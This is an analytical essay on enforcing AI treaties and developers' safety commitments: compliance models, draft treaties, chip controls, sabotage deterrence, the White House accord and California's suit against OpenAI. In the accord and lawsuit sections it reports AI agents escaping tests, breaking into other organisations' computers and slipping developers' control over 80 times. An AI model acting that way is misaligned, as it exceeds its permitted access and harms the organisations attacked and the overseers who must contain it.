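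Leaving the treaty can also speed up the violator's AI development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They follow by training on the outputs of American models and adopting methods that American companies have already proved. If the leading state responds to a breach by racing, it gives the violator new work to copy.

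The case for leaving is much stronger when the breach threatens only relative power. Suppose B's oversized run produces a model that endangers nobody by itself but helps B's armed forces plan their logistics. A can restore the balance by training a similar model, and loses little except the money. In the earlier decision threshold, leaving might then be worth 7 to A instead of 2. If B's return to compliance is still worth 10 and coercion still sets A back by 1, A should coerce only if it has at least a one-in-three chance of success, compared with one in eight when leaving is worth 2.

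A can match B only if it has kept the necessary chips and staff and is not too far behind. The two governments may also disagree about what kind of breach B has committed. B may sincerely believe its model is harmless, while A sees it as a step towards something neither could control.

### A model of rivals who might cheat

*Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon for the American research organisation RAND, models two states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Neither state can directly observe whether the other is complying.

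In the model's first stage, each state chooses how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry beyond what its domestic policy requires, for example by registering large computing facilities, licensing developers and auditing data centres. In the second stage, each state chooses in every period until AGI arrives whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret.

The first stage matters because a government that does not know what its own companies are training cannot prove to a rival that it is complying. Transparency does a state little good if its rival stays opaque, so each may decline to build the oversight because it doubts the other will. Both can then race even though both would have preferred restraint. Sytsma and Moon find that the feasibility of restraint depends on the rival for which transparency is more burdensome. They suggest that a state consider taking on part of its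 rival's burden through technical help or shared monitoring, and that governments invest in ways to verify compliance without revealing secrets.

In the second stage, a state that expects to suffer from the catastrophic risk its cheating creates is partly deterred by that risk alone. But a state that cheats purely to reach AGI first will stop only if it expects its rival to find out.

The payoffs used earlier can illustrate this, in a simpler game than RAND's. B gets 3 in each period if it complies, 5 if it cheats and 1 once A has caught it and ended the restraint. Let d be the chance that A detects cheating in the period when it happens, and h the chance that AGI arrives before the next period and ends the game. B complies if

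δ(1 − h) ≥ 1/(1 + d).

With δ = 0.9, this limits how near AGI can seem before B starts to cheat.

| Chance that A detects cheating | Highest chance of AGI before the next period at which B complies |
|---|---|
| 100% | 44% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 25% | 11% |

Now suppose cheating also risks an accident, with an expected loss to B of 1. B's gain from cheating falls from 2 to 1, and with a 50 per cent chance of detection the limit rises from 26 to 44 per cent. If the expected loss is 2 or more, B complies even if A cannot detect any cheating.

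Violations would probably be hard to detect. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the 1963 test ban covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but left out underground tests, which nobody could then detect from a distance. A data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

Punishment deters less as AGI approaches because there is less time left in which to punish. If B thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that AGI will arrive before the next period, it still gains 2 by cheating. Its expected loss from the threat of ending the agreement is only about 0.1 when A detects half of all cheating and 0.2 when A detects all of it, so better inspections can hardly help at that point.

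Sytsma and Moon therefore recommend tying what a state gets after AGI to how it behaved before. In the illustration, suppose every state that A has not caught cheating receives a benefit when AGI arrives, such as a share of the profits or access to the other side's models. With a 50 per cent chance of detection and a 90 per cent chance of AGI before the next period, B complies if this benefit is worth a little over 4.

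A promise to share the benefits of AGI is hard to make believable. If B builds AGI first, it may no longer need anything that A could withhold. If A builds it first, A may decide not to share, and B will foresee that. A third party would probably have to hold some of the benefit before AGI arrived. RAND advises developing these instruments early, while the ordinary threat of detection and punishment can still back them up.

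### What two draft treaties provide

Scher and colleagues belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is by people associated with the institute and has similar terms. Both proposals would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. Developers have already exceeded this cap, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations. Both would also require monitoring of large groups of AI chips.

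Under the *Tentative Draft*, a party accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A 15-member council can order an inspection by majority vote, and the host must then admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator hand over hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

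These actions range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and military attack. A single party may take them if it has credible evidence that anyone, member or not, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits. The council reviews the action only afterwards. Any unauthorised development over those limits counts as an attempt at superintelligence, so B's oversized run would qualify. Except in emergencies, the party must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

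The *Tentative Draft* puts unusual emphasis on assurance. It requires a state that uses protective action to announce publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and to stop once the treaty's agency certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased. These requirements meet the test for coercion. The other parties also promise not to retaliate against a proper protective action, but few governments would rely on that promise from a nuclear-armed state whose data centre they had bombed. The treaty also could not by itself settle whether protective action is legal, because the UN Charter prevails over other treaties and states that never signed have not consented to such action.

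Scher and colleagues describe a similar escalation that begins with diplomacy and economic sanctions and can proceed to other means of disrupting or slowing the violator's work. Their agreement differs mainly in who runs it. The United States and China are the first members of its council and are supposed to bring other countries into line together. This looks strong against a third country but weaker if the United States or China cheats, because the other would have to enforce the agreement more or less alone. The *Tentative Draft* gives all five permanent members of the UN Security Council a seat on its council but no veto.

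Both proposals must also account for breakout time, the time a state would need to build a prohibited system after deciding to ignore the agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that breakout might be quick under their proposal, because countries would keep their AI chips for permitted uses. They suggest it might take a decade or more if countries dismantled their chips and chip factories.

### When a member wants to leave

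The *Tentative Draft* lets a party leave on the same "supreme interests" condition as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But the party must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, surrender or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, the remaining parties can still take protective action if it starts working towards superintelligence.

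This prevents a violator from escaping a penalty by withdrawing, as Canada did under the Kyoto Protocol, but the same terms bind the victim. If B cheats and A withdraws in response, A has to give up its own chips and risks attack if it resumes large training runs. Withdrawal is then no remedy, and A must rely on coercing B. Helfer thinks states accept deep commitments more readily when they have the option of leaving, so governments that want that option may refuse to sign.

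Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, would make leaving much easier. He recommends four months' notice for a cap signed by China and the members of NATO. He imagines that a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began could be free of the cap by the time the data centre was finished. With 12 months' notice, the member would still be bound for eight months after that.

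Finke says the recommendation assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up, and that construction will not get faster. Four months is fairly short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Under the *Tentative Draft*, members would deny the same outsider chips and, if necessary, attack its data centre, so they would have less need to leave quickly.

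A short notice period also helps a member that wants to leave lawfully so that it can do what the treaty forbids, and Finke's agreement has few ways to punish a member that breaks the rules without giving notice. He assumes that the great powers face only minor material penalties and comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation is a weak restraint if a breach loses a state no more goodwill than the withdrawals Schmidt studied, because a government that expects a decisive lead in AI would accept that loss.

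### From denying chips to using force

The mildest serious penalty is to stop selling the violator AI chips and the machines that make them. No single government controls the supply. Robert Trager's December 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* lists Dutch lithography machines, German optical equipment, South Korean memory, and chipmaking materials from Japan and Taiwan. A violator might therefore find it hard to replace what it had lost, but the suppliers would all need to agree to stop selling, and any of them might prefer to continue.

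Denying B new chips works slowly, because B can keep using the ones it has. B may also smuggle chips, rent computing power abroad or make its own chips. Better algorithms let the same chips do more each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, B could do with its existing chips what would have taken nine times as many when the embargo began. This is one reason they would restrict algorithm research as well as chips.

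Another approach is to build the penalty into the hardware. Finke describes proposals under which the parties would collectively hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt another's development by withholding its key. This would work almost at once, without waiting for a shortage to take effect. It would be most useful against an open breach in a declared data centre, because a state planning a secret training run would use chips without the lock or try to remove it.

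If A can use such a lock to shut down B's data centres over a training run, it can also do so during a trade dispute, so B may fear that complying with the treaty will not protect it. B will probably accept the arrangement only if the lock can stop prohibited training without affecting other uses, or if A has just as much to lose. Finke hopes for such infrastructure but assumes in his analysis that it will not exist.

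In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a plan that avoids the need for consent by removing the ability to train new models. Nautilus interviewed two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For perhaps ten years, factories would switch from making chips that can train new models to making "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are practically useless for training. A violator would have to restart production of training chips before it could expand its training capacity. Somebody would still have to monitor the training chips already in use until they wore out.

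Any state can impose general economic sanctions. They can do far more damage than a chip embargo because they affect the whole economy, but they also cost the sender more, especially when both economies are as large as those of the United States and China. Judging by Pape's cases, they would probably work too slowly to stop a four-month training run, although they might influence B's decision about the next one.

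Sabotage is faster. An intelligence agency might corrupt a training run or damage the data centre's power supply without anyone crossing a border. But the agency has to know where the run is taking place and find a way in, and B may repair the damage or move the work. If the damage looks like an accident, B may not realise that anyone is making a demand. Secret sabotage is therefore brute force in Schelling's sense. It becomes coercion only if B knows who is responsible and believes that the sabotage will stop when B stops the run.

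A military attack could destroy a data centre within hours, if A knows where it is and can reach it. But B might already have copied the partly trained model elsewhere, and might retaliate or continue training at a better-hidden site. An attack can also leave the attackers knowing less than before, as happened with Iran's enriched uranium after the 2025 bombing. Although a data centre is more conspicuous than a few hundred kilograms of uranium, a trained model is much easier to hide than either.

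### Can the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes to deter bids for AI dominance without relying on a treaty. It predicts that if a state made such a bid, its rivals would sabotage the effort before it succeeded, by means ranging from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on infrastructure, and that this threat would keep any state from trying. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

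*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the idea is useful but the threat is not credible. It says that neither the United States nor China could carry out the threat without nuclear weapons, and that neither would want to start a nuclear war over a training run.

A severe penalty can deter B without being very likely, provided B's gain from the breach is small by comparison. In the compliance condition, s(q + r − 1) > g, suppose B would lose 40 from sabotage (s), would gain 4 from the breach (g), and is 90 per cent sure of being left alone if it complies (r). B then complies if it thinks the chance of sabotage otherwise (q) is above 20 per cent. But if B believes that winning the race would make it dominant, the same belief that makes its rivals want to sabotage it, its gain might be 30, and the required chance rises to 85 per cent.

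The threat also needs a clear limit. Without a treaty, B cannot be sure how much progress its rivals will tolerate, or whether stopping now will satisfy them. A cap on training runs would set that limit, and inspections would let B prove that it had stopped. Threatening sabotage might therefore work better as the last resort of a treaty than as a substitute for one, provided the states making the threat could carry it out.

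Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. When the two play a prisoner's dilemma once, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Rivals who meet only once have no future dealings to protect, and governments that expect AGI within months are in nearly the same position, for the reason Sytsma and Moon give. Root also finds that the option of striking first makes the rivalry less stable.

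There is little evidence about how real governments would behave. RAND has begun to study the question with Breakwater, a game about when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down (*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, 2026).

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, prefer to make the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that a rival would gain less by attacking it and the United States would not have to interrupt its own progress. This could reduce tension in an unregulated race, but it would be a drawback under a treaty, because data centres that can survive a rival's attack can also survive one meant to enforce the cap.

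### Can American chip controls coerce China?

The United States already denies China many advanced chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters in any country need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That threshold is nearly fifty times the size of cluster that the *Tentative Draft* would put under monitoring. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates.

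China has no reason to expect relief from these controls whatever it does, so r in the compliance condition is zero, and the controls give it no reason to comply however much they hurt. Iacoviello saw the same weakness in earlier controls.

The United States uses the rule to coerce third countries. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. A government can avoid these penalties by policing its own data centres.

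To use chips as leverage over China, the United States would have to make some of the controls conditional, for example by promising to lift them if China complies. If China thought the United States 70 per cent likely to keep that promise, a penalty of 10 would carry an expected weight of 7, which is still more than a gain of 4 from breaking the treaty. The new rule leaves some room for this because officials will review licence applications case by case (Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026)). The United States could also threaten more restrictions. Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten severe limits on trade to get a mutual deal.

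American proposals have so far tended to combine restraint with keeping the lead. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown together with tighter export controls, to keep the lead of democracies "as large as possible". China's foreign ministry dismissed this as fearmongering, and The Brussels Times notes that a slowdown binding both countries would preserve the American lead. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that complying would bring no relief from American pressure.

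Tighter controls may also be the wrong tool for a state that is behind. The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the outcome depends on the gap between the two states, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one possible outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. Cutting the laggard's chip supply does not end this situation in the model, but a greater fear of catastrophe on the laggard's part does. Sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing might therefore improve compliance more than further controls would, because it would lower the gain that China sees in cheating.

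A treaty could use chip controls to give China an incentive to join and stay. Under the *Tentative Draft*, the treaty's agency would normally approve sales of AI chips between members and refuse sales to outsiders, so China would gain access to chips by joining and lose it by leaving. Sales of chipmaking equipment would depend on how likely the buyer seemed to divert it or withdraw from the treaty. The United States would give up part of its technological lead, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback of their plan. More chips in China would also shorten China's breakout time if it later decided to cheat.

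### A standards body in place of a treaty

Trager sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI for now, and proposes making access to chips conditional without one. His *Foreign Affairs* essay calls for an international body that would set AI safety standards, certify countries whose regulations meet them, and ask its members to trade AI technology only with those countries. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) had proposed a similar scheme, in which a country could be certified only if it also applied the import and export restrictions to uncertified countries.

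His model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. Without sending inspectors into banks, it judges whether a country's laws and regulators are adequate and puts those that fail on a grey or black list. Its members then apply stricter checks to transactions with blacklisted countries. Many banks stop doing business there, because a mistake could lead to enormous fines and the loss of the relationships they need to clear dollar payments. The task force has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

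Trager thinks an AI body of this kind could be running within months. Countries that met the standards would keep trading chips, cloud computing and models. Members would refuse to supply countries that didn't meet them, and would refuse to buy AI products that depended on those countries. Hathaway and Shapiro call this outcasting. It would also give countries better assurance than the American controls do, because a country can see which law it has to pass to get off the list.

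One advantage is that the body could check a country's laws without inspectors, because anyone can read them. But a government can pass a good law and then run a secret project. Trager would look for violations in data from the companies that supply computing power, which would help detect violations by private developers more than those at a military data centre. The threat of exclusion is also weaker against the two leading powers. A small country cannot do without the dollar system, but the United States and China could each build advanced AI for some time after being cut off, and each supplies things the other members need. Trager expects both to join, especially if their trading partners do.

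### One covert breach

Suppose A and B are nuclear-armed members of a treaty like the *Tentative Draft*. A's satellites detect unexplained power use at a remote site in B. A's analysts think there is a 60 per cent chance that the power is being used for a prohibited training run, which would finish in about four months.

A complains and asks for an inspection. B has five days to explain itself and, if the council approves the inspection, another day to open the site. Suppose a guilty government would refuse nine times out of ten, and an innocent one with military secrets to protect would refuse two times out of ten. If B refuses, A's confidence that B has broken the treaty rises from 60 to 87 per cent. The request has delayed A by perhaps two weeks.

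The values in the table are hypothetical and assume for now that B is guilty. B's return to compliance is worth 10 to A, and leaving is worth 2 because of the shared harm.

| Response | Cost of trying (c) | Result if it fails (f) | Chance of success A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold consent for the hardware | 0.5 | 2 | 6% |
| Deny new chips | 1 | 2 | 12.5% |
| General sanctions | 2 | 2 | 25% |
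| Sabotage | 2 | 0 | 40% |
| Military attack | 4 | −100 | 96% |

The first three responses would be worth trying with only a modest chance of success, but they probably lack even that, because B already has its chips, the chips probably have no lock, and sanctions will not do enough damage within four months. A might still impose sanctions to discourage B's next run. A military attack would be worth the risk only if A were almost certain that it would work, because failure could lead to nuclear war.

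The remaining option is sabotage, which is worth 4 to A if B is guilty and sabotage has a 60 per cent chance of stopping the run. If B is innocent, A has attacked a partner that was keeping its word, wrecked the agreement and ended up with −2. Tolerating the suspected breach is worth 10 if B is innocent and, say, nothing if it is guilty. Before A requested an inspection, sabotage was worth 1.6 on average and tolerating the breach was worth 4. After B's refusal, sabotage is worth about 3.2, leaving the agreement is worth 2 and tolerating the breach is worth 1.3, so the refused request has made sabotage a better option than tolerating the breach.

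A should threaten B before acting against it. A could tell B privately what it knows, name the site, and promise to do nothing if inspectors confirm within a week that the run has stopped. This warning gives B a chance to repair or hide its equipment, so A would want to make the offer only if it had more than one way to reach it.

The answer depends on how B would retaliate and what its model threatens. If retaliation made failure worth −10 instead of 0, sabotage would need a 70 per cent chance of success, and A should leave the treaty instead, if the terms allow it. If B's model threatened only the balance of power, leaving would be worth 7 and sabotage would need a 90 per cent chance of success even with the milder retaliation, so A would do better to leave and train its own model.

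## How can an AI developer be held to its commitments?

AI developers have promised to test their models, contain them during tests and have outsiders check their work. A government has more power over a company on its territory than over another state, since it can pass a law, sue the company and fine it. But few of these promises have been written into law. So the governments, rival developers, customers and employees who rely on them must choose between coercion and exit, much as a wronged state does.

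### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That summer, AI models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. The best-known case was in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

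Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and give an independent committee of its board the power to have problems fixed. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". According to PYMNTS, the companies do not have to publish their audit results, so outsiders may never learn of a breach.

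The accord's wording is also weak. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* contrasts it with the security agreements that its writer used to negotiate with companies for the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States. By law, those agreements had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies only "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls, and nobody can show that such a statement has been broken. They use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly. This criticism is slightly overstated, because a later sentence, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, says that the companies "are committed to doing this". But the accord does not define the "robust" controls it asks for.

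The Biden administration obtained a more detailed set of voluntary commitments in 2023, and companies kept them unevenly. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and three co-authors scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent overall and 17 per cent on protecting models from theft. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, especially on security, but outsiders could not tell.

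### When a broken promise is deception

A public promise can be legally enforceable even if the document containing it is not. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers. If a developer says that outside auditors check its controls and none do, it has arguably deceived its customers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers this the accord's hidden enforcement mechanism. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, though the investigation is not limited to the accord.

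This route is slow because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It must first obtain an order telling the company to stop, and can then seek fines if the company violates it. That second stage is coercion in the sense used here, because the company avoids further fines by complying.

Deception law also punishes a developer for making a false statement rather than for lacking a safeguard. A developer that openly announces it will no longer hire auditors has misled nobody about its future conduct. It is like a state that leaves a treaty instead of secretly violating it. The law makes secret violations riskier, but it lets a company withdraw its promise. It also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against making specific promises.

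Assurance is also a problem. The Cato Institute asks whether a clean audit would protect a developer from legal action, and whether the government might use export controls as well as fines against a company. The accord settles neither question. The threat of punishment gives a developer less reason to pay for an audit if it thinks the government may punish it even when the audit is clean. In the compliance condition, s(q + r − 1) > g, this means that r is low.

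### Laws with fines

Several laws now require some of what companies used to promise voluntarily.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A large developer therefore breaks the law if it violates its own published framework. But the company writes the framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

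New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and its fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. These audits would do some of the checking that the White House accord leaves to the companies.

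The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a violator up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

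These fines differ enormously in size. Consider a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion that would lose $500 million by delaying a model to test it properly. The American fine of $1 million equals about ten minutes of its revenue, while the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. Suppose the developer thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of receiving the maximum fine if it breaks the rules and a 10 per cent chance if it complies. Complying would then reduce its expected fine by $1.05 billion in Europe, enough to make it wait, but by only $700,000 in America.

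The state laws may still help by making breaches visible. An incident report can lead to an investigation, a lawsuit or a loss of customers, any of which could cost far more than the fine. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reports that OpenAI has proposed copying recent and pending state laws into federal law. This suggests the duties are not very burdensome for a company of its size, although OpenAI may also prefer one national rule to many local ones.

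### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, already had a binding promise from OpenAI when its agents attacked Hugging Face. He was one of the officials who approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he secured an agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. Because OpenAI wanted the state's approval, the state could demand binding commitments rather than just a moral obligation.

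After an investigation, Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He claims that OpenAI engaged in unfair or deceptive business practices, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing. He also claims that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

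OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on what happened. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta's complaint still calls the company's safety promises deceptive. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

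The state is asking for $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for each violation. If a court counted only the 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people deceived, and with one million deceived customers the total would be $5 billion.

The other remedies may matter more. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order the company to change how it tests models. That order would be coercive, because a company that defies a court order faces penalties until it obeys. A fine for July's attack would mainly deter future attacks.

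California has no practical way to leave its relationship with OpenAI, and enforcement could be expensive for the state. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. OpenAI could move jobs and investment elsewhere, but it would still be subject to California's consumer law as long as it had customers there.

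### Rivals that relax their own safeguards

A developer that spends months making a model safe can lose business to a competitor that does not. Some developers have therefore reserved the right to relax their safety commitments. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025.

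In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic's competitors had never made this promise, so the company was not responding to a breach. Any competitor without comparable safeguards can likewise trigger the competitor clauses, even if it has broken no promise.

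These clauses are a form of exit. Neither 2025 version required the company to restore its safeguards once the competitor had added its own, so a competitor gained no relief by adding them. Adding that requirement could make a clause coercive.

OpenAI and Anthropic reasoned that one more poorly guarded model adds little danger once another is available. That is plausible for deliberate misuse, because a criminal will pick whichever model has the weakest safeguards. It is much less plausible for accidents, because if each of two models might escape from a test, relaxing the controls on the second adds to the risk of disaster.

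The clauses may deter competitors slightly, because a developer that drops its safeguards to save time gains less if its rivals then do the same. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than its competitor makes its clause safer but weakens the deterrent, because the competitor keeps part of its advantage.

The rival also has to know what safeguards its competitor uses. Since the White House accord does not require companies to publish audits, one developer could easily misjudge another's safeguards and relax its own by mistake. The other might then cite that as a reason to relax too. Public audits would reduce this danger, as would the outside evaluators that some developers have agreed to admit.

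### Why rivals cannot easily punish together

Suppose three developers agree to limit the computation in their training runs and one exceeds the limit. The other two might want to deny it computing power or jointly refuse to license technology to it. In the United States, both the agreement and the punishment could be illegal.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, explains that courts judge most collaborations by weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. Courts treat some agreements as illegal without weighing these effects, including "naked" agreements to restrict output, which have no other purpose. A court might see a pact to slow AI development as one of these, and if it did, a safety motive would probably not save the pact. An agreement to fund safety research jointly,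 with each company setting its own development schedule, would carry much less legal risk. A law on joint research gives only partial protection.

Even publicly supporting a slowdown can expose developers to lawsuits. Amodei called for one in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined the call the same day. On 18 September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. If the subscribers prove an illegal agreement and losses from it, American law entitles them to three times those losses. A developer considering a joint embargo against a cheat would have to include the risk of such damages in c, the cost of coercion, and would already be tempted to leave enforcement to others.

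Amodei's proposal has three steps, and the first avoids the antitrust problem. Each developer would give independent evaluators ongoing access to its systems, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators could not punish a breach, but they would make it more likely that others found out. In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on limits or checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into computer systems at a certain rate would need to pass specified safety tests before its developer could continue. Amodei accepts that this would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. The third step would extend the arrangement to other countries, with inspections.

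In November he proposed that the government do the enforcing, with the power to block risky training. This would remove most of the antitrust difficulty, because a government that punishes a violator under its own law does not form a cartel. However, Congress would first have to pass the law.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied on 4 December that developers could easily game perplexity and that it misses much of what makes a model capable. If he is right, a developer could cheat while appearing to comply, and the others would have no clear breach to punish. If the developers themselves agreed on the limits, they would also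 need some protection from antitrust law.

A rival acting alone has more freedom. It can publicise a competitor's failure, or sue for false advertising if the competitor's misleading safety claims have taken business from it. A supplier of chips or computing power can generally decide on its own to stop selling to a developer, unless it is using a monopoly to exclude competitors. Nvidia could do more damage this way than any rival laboratory, but it would lose a large customer.

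### Customers and employees

A customer who cancels a contract after a developer breaks a safety promise is using exit. This protects a business that mainly worries about the developer's agents leaking its data, but it does not protect it from an accident that would affect everybody. The next developer may also be no safer, since three of the accord's signatories had disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments.

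Large customers can use the threat of withdrawing their business to coerce a developer by writing its safety promise into the contract. A bank might reserve the right to suspend payments if an auditor finds a serious problem, and agree to resume them once the developer has fixed it. The developer would then know what the customer wanted and what it would gain by complying, which it could not learn from a thousand individual cancellations made for different reasons.

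Employees are harder to replace than most customers. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in early September 2026, saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". A resignation like this can draw public attention, but it is not tied to a demand that the company could meet. It also removes an internal critic, and Hirschman worried about this loss in organisations whose most demanding members leave first. SB 53's whistleblower protections give employees a way to report a danger without leaving.

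Employees have more power when they threaten to leave together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Within five days Altman was back and most of the board had left. The demand was clear, the threat was easy to withdraw, and carrying it out would have destroyed much of the company's value. But the demand concerned who should run OpenAI rather than a safety promise, and employees who own shares in a fast-growing company may be less united behind a demand to slow it down.

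### Access to foreign markets

Countries without leading AI developers can still decide which AI products may be sold to their citizens. In *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, LaForge and Orr (2026) propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members open their combined markets only to developers that follow common safety rules. Developers would have to test models before release and submit to independent audits. The proposal is aimed at an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

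This uses exclusion as coercion. Like Trager's proposed standards body, it offers fairly good assurance, because the conditions for getting back in are public. One government's market may be too small to matter, so LaForge and Orr want governments to combine their markets.

The threat works only if enough members stay in the coalition. Suppose the markets are worth 10 to a developer and meeting the rules would cost it 4. With q = 0.8 and r = 0.9, the threat has a weight of 7, and the developer complies. If members with half the sales drop out, the weight falls to 3.5, and the developer gives up the remaining markets. Each government will be tempted to drop out, because if it stays, its businesses would lose access to the best models while foreign competitors kept using them. The American government might add to the pressure by treating the rules as a trade barrier.

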